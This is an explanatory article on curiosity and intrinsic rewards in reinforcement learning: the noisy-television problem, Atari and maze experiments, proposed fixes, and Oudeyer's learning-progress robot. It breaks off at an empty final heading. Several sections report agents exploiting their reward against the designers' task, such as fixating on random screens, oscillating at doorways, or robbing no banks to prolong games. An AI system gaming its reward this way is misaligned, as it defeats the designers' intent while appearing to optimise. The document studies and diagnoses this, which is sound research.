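# Predicting and explaining learning agents driven by curiosity and other intrinsic motivation

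## Intrinsic reward, and what it means to predict or explain an agent

Intrinsic motivation, in machine learning, means rewarding a learning program for events in its own experience, such as meeting something new or predicting something badly. This reward may be added to a reward for some task or used alone. Researchers use it chiefly when task rewards are so rare that a program acting at random would almost never find one. It often helps, but it also produces behaviour that puzzles observers who consider only the task. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. After collecting the points it could reliably get, the program would jump back and forth over a moving skull, risking a life each time for no points. But it was also rewarded for unfamiliar screens, and close encounters with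 skulls may well have stayed unfamiliar, so the jumping may have earned it reward that the score didn't show.

### The learning loop

Programs of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, a loop of trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, is in some state and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into an action, or more often into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent collects.

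Later rewards count for less in this total. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 300 steps away for 5%. At γ = 0.999, the figures are 90% and 74%. Burda and colleagues point out that rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* are hundreds of steps apart even under the best play, so a difference of less than 0.01 in γ can determine whether a distant reward has any real influence on the next move.

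To choose well now, the agent needs an estimate of what will follow. The value function is its learned estimate of the total discounted reward from a given state onward. A close relative, written Q(s, a), is the estimate for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out the condition that correct estimates satisfy, the Bellman equation:

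Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent learns by moving the left side slightly towards the right side after each step, which spreads the influence of a reward backwards along the path that led to it. An agent may therefore walk down an empty corridor to reach a reward forty steps further on, and the reward it receives in the corridor does not explain why it is there.

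### Two rewards in one number

Agents with intrinsic motivation usually learn from a sum:

r = e + βi

The agent's total reward is r = e + βi, where the extrinsic reward e comes from the task, the intrinsic reward i comes from the agent's own experience, and β is a weight that the designer picks. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this form and notes that researchers typically train an agent on r but measure its performance on e alone. Much of what seems strange about these agents comes from this difference between training and measurement.

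A made-up example shows how the weight β affects an agent's choices. An agent stands at a fork. The left path pays one point and leads to a place the agent has visited 100 times, while the right path pays nothing and leads to a dead end it has visited once. The intrinsic reward is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, and the agent considers only the next step. With β = 0.3, the left path is worth 1.03 and the right path 0.3, so the agent goes left. With β = 2, the left path is worth 1.2 and the right path 2, so it goes right. Once it has visited the dead end three times, the right path is worth only 1.15, and the agent goes left again.

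An intrinsic reward changes with what the agent has already seen, even if the maze stays the same, whereas an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment. Predicting what a curious agent will do at a fork in the maze therefore requires knowing its history as well as the formula for its reward.

### What the intrinsic part can be

The idea of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. In the 1960s Daniel Berlyne grouped novelty, surprisingness, incongruity and complexity as "collative variables", because each depends on comparing pieces of information. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) gives a typology of the computational versions, and their follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, bases its definition on Berlyne's work. By that definition, a motive to find surprising readings is intrinsic, whichever sensor they come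 from. A robot that drives to its charger because an internal sensor reads low has an extrinsic motive, even though the motive is internal, because it depends on what that sensor measures.

Oudeyer and Kaplan sort the possible measures into three groups. Knowledge-based measures compare the agent's predictions with what then happens. Competence-based measures compare the goals the agent sets itself with how far it reaches them. Morphological measures depend only on how the sensor channels relate to each other at the moment. The published cases of odd behaviour mostly involve knowledge-based measures. Several of these measures need a forward model, the part of an agent that predicts its next observation from the current state and an action. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, called it a world model and defined curiosity as the desire to improve it.

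The main forms of i are these:

- Visit count: i = 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s.
- Prediction error: i = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖², the squared distance between the forward model's prediction ŝ′ and the observation s′ that followed. If the model gives probabilities, the usual version is surprise, i = −log P(s′ | s, a).
- Learning progress: i = (prediction error before learning) − (prediction error after learning).
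- Information gain: i = KL(beliefs before ‖ beliefs after), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
- Empowerment: i = max I(A; S′ | s), the largest amount of information that the choice of action A can carry about the next observation S′, over all ways of choosing A.

Unlike the other intrinsic rewards, empowerment rewards control over future observations rather than learning about them. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes the idea behind the formula, which comes from Klyubin and colleagues. An action is a signal the agent sends into the world, the next observation is the signal it gets back, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them. A room with four doors that reliably open onto four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. Empowerment is zero if all four doors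 open onto the same room, or if each door opens onto a room picked at random each time, because the choice of door then makes no difference to where the agent ends up.

### Dice and unread books

The formulas for surprise and information gain seem to measure the same thing, but they give different results when an agent observes something it can never learn to predict.

Suppose one agent watches someone roll a fair die and another reads a book for the first time. At first, both are bad at predicting what comes next. The reader's uncertainty is reducible because more data removes it, and an agent with enough memory can predict every word on a second reading. Uncertainty about the next roll is irreducible. Even after a million rolls, when the agent has learned that each face has a one-in-six chance, it still can't predict which face will come up.

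*Merits of curiosity*, a simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea of agents driven only by intrinsic rewards, gives formulas for surprise and information gain. Its agents estimate each probability from counts of past outcomes, plus a small starting count for each possible outcome. Suppose an agent starts with a count of one for each face of the die. The first roll then gives 2.58 bits of surprise and 0.056 bits of information gain. After 600 rolls, with each face up 100 times, the next roll still gives 2.58 bits of surprise but only about 0.00001 bits of information gain. An agent rewarded for surprise can therefore keep getting reward from the die forever. Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991 that, in a world with random parts, a controller rewarded for its model's errors will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. Researchers now call this the noisy-television problem.

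Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. Error from too little data is reducible, and error from randomness in the environment is irreducible. The other two causes don't fit as neatly into either category. The model may lack necessary information or be too simple for the pattern, or training may fail to find a good fit that the model could have reached. A book in cipher contains no randomness, but if an agent's forward model is too small to break the cipher, the book produces prediction error as steadily as the die does.

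### Where the knowledge lies

Gruaz and colleagues simulate environments with 100 states, and the agent's forward model is a table of counts. Anyone can look up how often a given action in a given state led to a given result. Such a table does not scale to video games, where most screens occur at most once. Aubret and colleagues note that researchers use neural networks to approximate the policy and the Q function when state spaces are large or continuous. Researchers generally do the same for the forward model.

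What such an agent has learned is spread across the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The weights have no separate entry for "this room" or "that skull", and they don't record which kind of reward shaped them. One practical consequence, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues encountered, is that an exploratory drive encoded in the value function is hard to turn off. Setting β to zero after training changes how the agent's future rewards are calculated, but not the estimates it has already learned.

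### Three complaints under one word

"Irrational" can mean that an act is bad for the task, because it loses points or wastes time in which the agent could have earned some. Any agent with β above zero will do some of this, because the designer has chosen to reward other things too. A designer who wants to correct this can change the reward or its weight.

The word can also mean that an act is bad by the agent's own total reward, in that some other action had a higher value of r on the agent's own estimates. This happens often, because designers build chance into the choice of action. The agents of Gruaz and colleagues give every action some probability, with more for those with higher Q. Schmidhuber's algorithm chooses a share of its actions at random. A single strange move may therefore have no motive, extrinsic or intrinsic, and any motive we then proposed for it would be invented. A practical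 test is to check whether the move recurs regularly in the same place, since a random slip will not.

The last complaint is that learning went wrong: the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, but the estimate is false. Gruaz and colleagues give a clear example with agents driven by empowerment. Their environment had four rooms: one with many entrances that was hard to leave, one with many exits, one where moves had partly random results, and one plain room. The room with many exits offers the most control, so these agents should prefer it. But agents that had to learn the layout mostly stayed in the region they already knew, which was usually the room that was hard to leave. They underestimated the empowerment available in unexplored regions because they could not yet predict what their actions would do there. When agents with the same reward were given a correct model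 of the whole environment, they spent most of their time in the room with many exits.

The false model is the immediate cause of the behaviour, but the reward is also partly responsible because it gave the agent no incentive to fill in the map. Letting the agent practise under another drive first could fix the model, while adding a term could fix the reward.

### Predicting, explaining and debugging

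People who say they want to understand an agent may want to predict what it will do, explain something it has done, or find out which part of it to change. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

We can sometimes predict an agent's behaviour from the reward formula alone, as Gruaz and colleagues do for surprise. As an agent gathers experience, its estimated probabilities approach the true ones. The average surprise from an action then approaches −Σ P log P, summed over the possible results. This is the entropy of the result, which measures how random it is, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. An agent that maximises surprise over the long run must therefore drift to wherever outcomes are random. In simulations of 10,000 steps, repeated 50 times, surprise-seeking agents with a correct model spent most of their time in the partly random room. By the same reasoning,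 information gain fades to zero everywhere, which leaves an agent choosing at random, and a reward for rarely visited states leads to roughly even coverage of the environment.

These predictions are good but limited, because they cover shares of time over a long run and not the agent's next move. While the agent is still learning, the layout of the environment matters as much as the formula. In one set of mazes, novelty-seeking agents were among the best at finding every state when the states lay in a line, but among the worst when the paths branched like a tree. These simulations also had no task reward or neural networks, so the results do not carry over directly to a game-playing agent trained on e + βi.

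An explanation comes after the act, so it faces a weaker test than a prediction does. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, but they say only that this "might" be so. They are right to be cautious, because if the agent had stayed well away from skulls, it would have been just as easy to explain that by the disadvantage of losing lives. An explanation is more credible if it also implies something nobody has yet checked, such as that the bonus is high during the act.

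Debugging an agent means finding the source of a fault, such as the reward formula, the weight β, the discount factor, the forward model or the training process. Schmidhuber traced the fault of error-seeking agents to the reward, and replaced error with the change in the model's reliability. In his partly random test world of 100 states, the forward model's error on the learnable part fell up to ten times faster with the new reward than under random exploration. He did not include the older error-seeking design in the comparison, so the experiment supports the new reward but does not measure how much of the old fault it fixed.

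Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used a bonus designed never to fade, so it would always partly influence the policy. To address this, they trained one network on a range of bonus weights β, including β = 0, with a separate set of estimates for each. The agent can then stop exploring by acting on the estimates for β = 0, which doesn't require anyone to explain its exploratory moves.

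## An agent in a maze that watches a television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early test of prediction-error curiosity. The researchers trained agents in 54 simulated environments with no task reward, rewarding them only when their forward models predicted badly. The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, a juggling task, an ant-like robot with eight joints, and two versions of a 3D maze. In the games, the researchers recorded the score to see what the agents had learned but did not use it in training.

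### Playing without a score

The reward for each step was

i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees (the last four screens, in the games), a is its action and x′ is what it sees next. The function φ turns a screen into a list of numbers called features. The forward model f predicts the features of the next screen rather than the screen itself. Apart from constants, this squared error equals surprise for a model whose predicted distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on f's output.

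With the best choice of φ, the curious agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and with the second best, in 70%. Random play is a low bar, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In *Breakout*, for example, each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the remaining bricks form a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore has to hit bricks, which also earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty often raises the score.

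In some other games, the curious agents did worse than random play, and the paper gives *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as examples of poor results. In *Pong*, the agent's score levelled off while its games kept getting longer, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the agent had stopped improving, when it was getting better at keeping the ball in play. When both players were driven by curiosity, the rallies eventually grew so long that the Atari emulator broke and began cycling through random background colours, and the agent's play collapsed.

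The agents also avoided dying, although nothing in their reward penalised death. Reinforcement learning programs usually receive a signal when a game ends, and they count no reward beyond that point. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can reveal the real task. In *Breakout*, for instance, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, death is another transition, which returns the agent to the start of the game. The agent has seen the start many times and predicts it well, so it earns little reward there. This explanation implies that the same agent should be less careful with its lives if the game had a different, unpredictable opening each time.

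### What the features leave out

The reward depends on φ as much as on the game. If φ gave every screen the same features, the forward model would soon predict them perfectly and nothing would be worth exploring. If φ kept every pixel, the agent would earn reward for every flicker it failed to predict, however trivial. Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, sufficient (keeping everything important) and stable (not changing during training), and compared four candidates:

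| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable | Result in the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes | Poor everywhere |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No | Good, but somewhat unstable |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games |

Random features come from a neural network whose weights stay at their random starting values, so the forward model at least has a fixed target. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress screens into a short code and rebuild them from it.

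Inverse dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive screens. Clouds drifting across the sky don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and an agent with these features gets no reward for failing to predict clouds. However, the network may also leave out important things that the agent can't yet affect.

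To predict what a curious agent will pursue, we therefore need to know its features as well as its history and reward formula. The choice of features can also matter when the environment changes. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then moved them to other levels. Both random and inverse dynamics features helped on another daytime level, but only inverse dynamics features helped on a level with a night-time colour scheme.

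### The television

The 3D maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of +1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time.

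To test whether the noisy-television problem would appear in practice, Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse dynamics features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. The effect was milder than usually described. For example, *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an agent that eventually stays in front of the television forever.

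A made-up example shows why the television is so attractive. Suppose the agent already knows that the television has eight equally likely channels. Each press of the button gives log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats of surprise (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Suppose a corridor gives 4 nats on the first visit, and this amount halves with each later visit as the agent learns what the corridor looks like.

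| Visit | Corridor | Television | Corridor, total so far | Television, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.08 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.08 | 6 | 4.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.08 | 7 | 6.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.08 | 7.5 | 8.32 |

The corridor gives the agent more reward than the television on the first visit, but less on every later visit. The agent can never get more than 8 nats in total from the corridor. The television has no such limit because, as with the die, more experience doesn't make its next result any easier to predict.

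The agent in the maze was rewarded for squared error rather than surprise, but the result is similar. When eight pictures are equally likely, a forward model's best prediction is the average of their features. If the features of any two pictures are a distance D apart, the average squared error of that prediction is 7D²/16, and more training won't reduce it.

The goal has to compete with this steady bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of +1 that is 200 steps away is worth about 0.13 now. If the agent watches television forever and gets 2.08β per step, where β is the weight of the curiosity bonus, the total is worth 208β. With β = 0.01, that is 2.08, about 16 times the value of the goal, so an agent that stays at the screen is correctly maximising the reward it was given. At this distance, the goal would win only if β were below about 0.0006, though a closer goal would win at a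 higher β. These figures leave out the bonus from any surprises on the way to the goal.

### The same fault without a television

Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in their games, so they built the television. Soon afterwards, in the random network distillation paper, they came across the effect unintentionally. They were comparing a bonus for forward-model error with their new bonus, whose prediction target contains no randomness. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents averaged 8,152 with the new bonus, 400 with the forward-model bonus and 2,497 with no exploration bonus, so the forward-model bonus seems to have made the agent play worse.

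The researchers saw the trained agent going back and forth between two rooms. They traced this to sticky actions, a standard setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use this setting so that agents can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, it means the agent can't know which room it will see after its next step.

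Sticky actions make every step slightly random, but the agent may have settled at a doorway because the randomness produces a larger squared error there. Suppose a step has one result with probability 1 − p and another with probability p, and the features of the two results are a distance D apart. The best prediction is again the average, which leaves an expected squared error of p(1 − p)D². In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the player a few pixels, so D is small, but at a doorway it changes the whole screen, so D is large. If p is 0.1 in both places and D is 1 in the room and 10 at the doorway, the reward per step is 0.09 in the room and 9 at the doorway.

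The same bonus helped in *Venture*, where the agent averaged 1,712 points, close to the 1,859 of random network distillation, while the agent without a bonus scored nothing. In *Private Eye*, though, the forward-model agent scored 33 points against 8,666 for random network distillation, and the researchers saw behaviour similar to the two-room oscillation.

If sticky actions cause the problem, an agent that seeks prediction errors should explore well without them. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) tests this with BYOL-Explore, another agent of this kind. With sticky actions and no task reward, the agent stopped finding new rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* almost at once, but it explored the game successfully without sticky actions. This is better evidence than watching the agent, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with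 it.

Randomness can also be part of a game's rules. In *Bank Heist*, the player drives through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police, and the banks move to random positions whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes published gameplay videos in which a curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. The agent kept triggering a reset that was different every time, which fits the explanation that curious agents avoid death because the restart always looks the same.

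The problem did not show in the game's score. An earlier version of *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent's score rose just as the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. New banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, so the agent robbed them without looking for them.

### Finding the cause of an error

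When an agent keeps returning to one place, a good first step is to find out why its forward model keeps predicting badly there. The four causes of prediction error in the random network distillation paper are a useful checklist, because each suggests a different test and fix.

- If the cause is too little data, the error will shrink as the agent returns. This is how curiosity should work, and it needs no repair.
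- If the cause is randomness, the same action from the same saved state will give different results when someone repeats it many times. The designer can then remove the randomness or change the reward so that it no longer pays.
- If the model lacks information or is too simple, the result will be the same every time, but the error will stay high. A larger model, or one that sees more of the situation, should do better.
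- If training has failed, the same model should do better after someone retrains it from scratch on the same recorded data.

Several causes can act together, so one positive test doesn't rule out the others.

Savinov and Lillicrap describe a case that looks like a noisy television but has a different cause. Their agents searched for a valuable object in a 3D maze while carrying a laser-like gadget that left marks on walls. The gadget was useless for this task, but an agent with inverse dynamics curiosity kept marking the walls instead of exploring. The marks were predictable in theory, but the agent's model apparently didn't capture enough of the physics to predict them. The third test should reveal this problem, which a search for randomness in the environment would miss.

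Their solution is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar places instead of for prediction errors. The agent stores observations from the current episode in memory. A neural network estimates whether the current view is only a few steps from any stored observation, and the agent gets a bonus only if it isn't. Once the agent has seen every channel on the television, all of them are in memory and no longer earn a bonus. This works only if the number of channels is limited, because a screen that always shows new pictures would keep producing observations that aren't in memory.

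### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract the part that the agent has learned to expect. Their forward model makes two predictions about the next observation. One is its average, μ, and the other is its variance, σ², which measures how widely the results will scatter around the average. The reward is

i = ‖s′ − μ‖² − η · (sum of the predicted variances)

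where s′ is the next observation and η sets how much to subtract. In front of the television, the model learns that its prediction will be wrong by a certain amount on average, and the subtraction cancels that amount. In a new corridor, the error should be larger than the model expected, so the agent still gets a reward.

A model could avoid blame for every error by predicting a huge variance everywhere. To prevent this, training minimises

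(squared error) / σ² + λ log σ²

for each part of the observation. A large σ² reduces the first term but increases the second. If the average squared error has settled at E, the minimum is at σ² = E/λ, and the average reward that remains is E(1 − η/λ). With η = λ = 1, the reward from pure noise is zero. With λ = 10 and η = 2, the agent still gets 80% of it.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this second setting in *Super Mario Bros.*, with an extra button that replaced the game screen with random pictures. The agent reached 1,092 units into the level without the button but only 451 with it. With λ = 1 and η = 2, it reached 616 without the button and 715 with it. The setting that protected least against noise therefore worked best when there was none, so a designer would need to know whether to expect noise.

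The formula's prediction failed in a simple grid of rooms where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. With η = λ = 1, which should have worked, the agent found only 5 new states with noise, compared with 85 without it. With λ = 0.1, it found 92 with noise and 100 without. The authors attribute this to the grid's mostly empty observations, which make the network less likely to predict any variance.

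With suitable settings, the method did well in the main experiments, which used five runs per method. Noise hardly affected its exploration of the grid, whereas an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored very little. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, the method clearly beat the alternatives when the noise button was available. Random network distillation got stuck in both games and in the grid, although many researchers had thought it immune to such traps.

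Another method thought to be safe trains several forward models and rewards the agent when they disagree. On a noisy screen, all the models should eventually predict the same average, so the disagreement should disappear. The method worked in the grid, but in *Mario* it did considerably worse when the screen showed random pixels than when it showed random photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that random network distillation and model disagreement fail when the trap contains too many new states.

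The subtraction method has a weakness where exploration matters most. As the paper notes, predictions of variance are unreliable for observations unlike those in the training data, and a curious agent is supposed to look for such observations. The model also learns its variance from its own prediction errors, which aren't labelled by cause. If it never learns the physics of marks on a wall, it should come to treat the marks as noise. The agent would then stop marking walls, which is good for the maze task, but it would also lose any incentive to learn about something that a better model could have learned to predict.

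In *Bank Heist*, one version of the agent discovered that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks. It could then drive around undisturbed for so long that a single game could outlast the planned training. Two of the five runs explored the maze well and two explored it extremely well, but the fifth stopped exploring. Robbing no banks was an efficient way for this agent to see the maze, though an observer who knew only the rules would probably find it very strange.

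### Explaining the result afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start instead from the observation that people can explain some events they couldn't have predicted. Suppose you bet that a hidden die will show a six, and you lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but if you know the rules of the game, you can explain the loss afterwards by working out that the die showed a number from one to five. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain it. We can therefore measure how well someone understands even an unpredictable event by how well they can explain it afterwards.

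The method uses three networks to turn this into a reward. The first takes the situation, the action and the result, and produces a list of numbers, Z, that should contain only the part of the result due to chance. The second reconstructs the result from the situation, the action and Z. The third estimates how much Z depends on the situation and the action. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for this dependence, and training adjusts the first two networks to minimize both.

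The third network keeps Z from simply being a copy of the result. If Z were a copy, reconstruction would be perfect everywhere, even in places the agent had never seen, and the agent would have no reason to explore. For a television, Z only has to contain the number of the channel that came up, which doesn't depend on where the agent was standing. What lies around a corner does depend on the agent's location, so Z can't contain it without a penalty, and the second network has to learn it.

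Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero in the situations the agent visits, even random ones, as long as the networks can represent the environment and training finds the best solution. These two conditions exclude the last two causes on the checklist, so the proof applies to the television but not to the marks on the wall.

They built the method into BYOL-Explore and compared the two versions in a small maze with several kinds of noise. When blocks in the maze moved at random, the original agent rarely got past the first two of four markers, while the new one explored the whole maze. When an agent could fill its view with random pixels by doing nothing, the original repeatedly chose to do nothing. Random network distillation also did much worse with this noise, but the new agent did as well as it had without noise. Each result comes from three runs.

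In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, the new agent found most of the rooms even without a task reward, and it did as well as the original when the researchers turned sticky actions off. This is the most convincing of their game results because the number of rooms directly measures exploration. On the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, they measured the score instead and ran each method once. The new agent scored higher in the large majority of these games.

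Their result for *Bank Heist* is harder to interpret, because we can infer little from a score in this game about how much an agent has explored. The original agent scored badly and the new one scored far better, which Jarrett and colleagues take as a sign of better exploration. But in the earlier paper by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the trapped agent scored highly, and its repaired version explored more and scored poorly.

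### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared the subtraction method with several others, including their own new method based on learning progress. One test used pairs of images of handwritten digits. After a 0, the same image always appeared again, and after a 1, a random image of a digit from 2 to 9 appeared. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used this task to show that their model eventually gives both kinds of pair the same reward. Hou and colleagues confirmed this, but the rewards took about 400 training steps to become equal, compared with 150 for their own method. Until then, the model gave the random pairs more reward, so an agent using it would watch the television for a while before moving on.

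They also tested a method that gives a bonus for observations far from anything in memory. It never stopped giving a bonus for the random digits. Savinov and Lillicrap proposed a different method, but this result shows the problem they avoided by limiting the number of channels.

In another test, the agent drove a simulated car, and Hou and colleagues measured how many combinations of position and speed it reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers.

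| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The subtraction method lost 60% of its coverage, a poor result for a method designed to ignore noise. But it had also done worse than all the others without noise, so something else was probably wrong as well. Its performance depends heavily on λ, so unsuitable settings are one possible explanation. The comparison used only five runs per method. The researchers who ran it had also designed the method that did best under noise. The same is true of the papers by Mavor-Parker and by Jarrett, so none of the three is an independent test.

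*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes a more recent method, which bases its reward on features that capture how observations relate in time. Its agent explored a grid of 256 by 256 squares, part of which showed random colours, and eventually visited every state. This is encouraging, but the noise was confined to one part of the grid. The test was harder in the experiments where agents got badly stuck, because those agents could usually produce new noise with a single action wherever they were. We also can't tell from full coverage how long the agent spent looking at the random colours before it moved on.

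## Curious robots whose behaviour keeps changing

An agent rewarded for learning progress earns reward when its predictions improve, so it should soon stop watching a random screen. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tested this reward on a Sony AIBO robot dog in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). In their Playground Experiment, the robot took up one activity after another and dropped each after a while, although nobody had programmed the sequence.

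### A robot on a play mat

The robot sat on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, bash or just look at. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. Two numbers set the direction of the head, two set the strength and angle of the bash, and one set the depth of the crouch. Three sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether the robot had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

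The robot had to learn to predict these sensor readings from its actions. It didn't know that it could only bite a toy that was in front of it, or that it had to look at a swinging toy to detect it. Each action took about a second, and the robot then waited for the toys to stop moving, so earlier actions had no effect on the next result. One run took nearly a day.

Oudeyer and colleagues describe the order of activities in one run:

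1. The robot tried all kinds of action equally often and rarely had a toy in view.
2. It stopped biting and bashing, and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed, again without looking at any particular toy.
5. It went back to looking, but now around one toy, which moved in and out of view.
6. It bit the biteable toy, often successfully, and returned to this a little later.
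7. It bashed the bashable toy, often successfully.

Under this reward, biting the air is worthwhile for as long as the robot gets better at predicting the result. It looks like a fault if we assume the robot was trying to bite the toy, but the robot had no such task.

To see how regular the order was, the researchers recorded several thousand actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of regular, successful biting in every run and one of bashing in 78% of runs. In 34% of runs, it first looked around, then bit and bashed without the right toy before biting and bashing with it. Biting usually came before bashing, perhaps because biting has three settings to learn, including the direction of the head, while bashing has four. In one unusual run, the robot was bashing the right toy before it focused on anything else.

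Someone who knew the design could therefore have predicted that the robot would learn to bite the toy, and would usually have been right to predict biting before bashing. But a prediction of the full sequence would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

### Regions, predictors and falling errors

The algorithm behind this behaviour works as follows:

1. The robot stores every experience: the sensor readings, the action and the readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
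2. When a region holds too many experiences (about 250), the robot splits it in two. It cuts along one sensor or action setting, at the value that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on the experiences in that region. In these experiments, the predictor looked up the most similar past experiences.
4. After each action, the robot adds the squared error of the prediction to the region's list of errors.
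5. The robot averages roughly the last 25 errors on the list and subtracts the result from the same average 15 entries earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress, and it is the robot's reward.
6. To choose its next action, the robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has made the most progress recently. It sometimes picks an action at random instead.

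Keeping a separate list of errors for each region prevents the robot from being rewarded merely for switching activities. Suppose it kept only one list, and its average error was 5 when gripping objects and 1 when watching a ball. It would earn a reward of 4 by switching from gripping to watching, without having learned anything. With separate lists, the robot compares its gripping errors only with its earlier gripping errors.

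Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot whose sounds affected a toy. Some frequencies made the toy move at random. Others made it jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. The rest made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After trying everything for about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, and later on those that made the toy stop. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. Over 100 repeats, it learned to predict the effects of its driving about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

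The researchers could also inspect the regions. The first split was at a frequency of 0.35, almost exactly at the border of 0.34 that they had set, and it separated the easy sounds from the others. The robot found this border without being told that sound mattered more than wheel speed. However, the researchers warn that the splitting rule produces many regions, which people can't easily interpret.

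### A corridor and a random screen

Suppose the error in a corridor starts at 4 and halves with each visit, while the average error at a random screen stays at 3. Without any smoothing, learning progress is the fall in error since the previous visit:

| Visit | Corridor error | Corridor progress | Screen error | Screen progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 3 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
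| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the screen from the second visit on, while one rewarded for learning progress prefers the corridor for as long as its error there keeps falling. The total learning progress from any place is the first error there minus the last, so the agent can get at most 4 from the corridor and nothing from the screen.

In practice, the error at the screen varies from one visit to the next, and a lucky prediction after an unlucky one looks like progress. The robot averages its errors to reduce this effect. If the errors are independent, comparing the averages in step 5 gives about a sixth as much chance variation as comparing two single errors.

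But averaging also delays the reward. By the 40th visit, the robot has almost nothing left to learn from the corridor. The older of the two averages still includes the first visits, however, so the robot calculates a progress of 0.32 from learning that happened much earlier. A robot may therefore keep doing something for a while after it has stopped learning from it, which would be hard to explain from its latest errors alone.

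### The same room a week later

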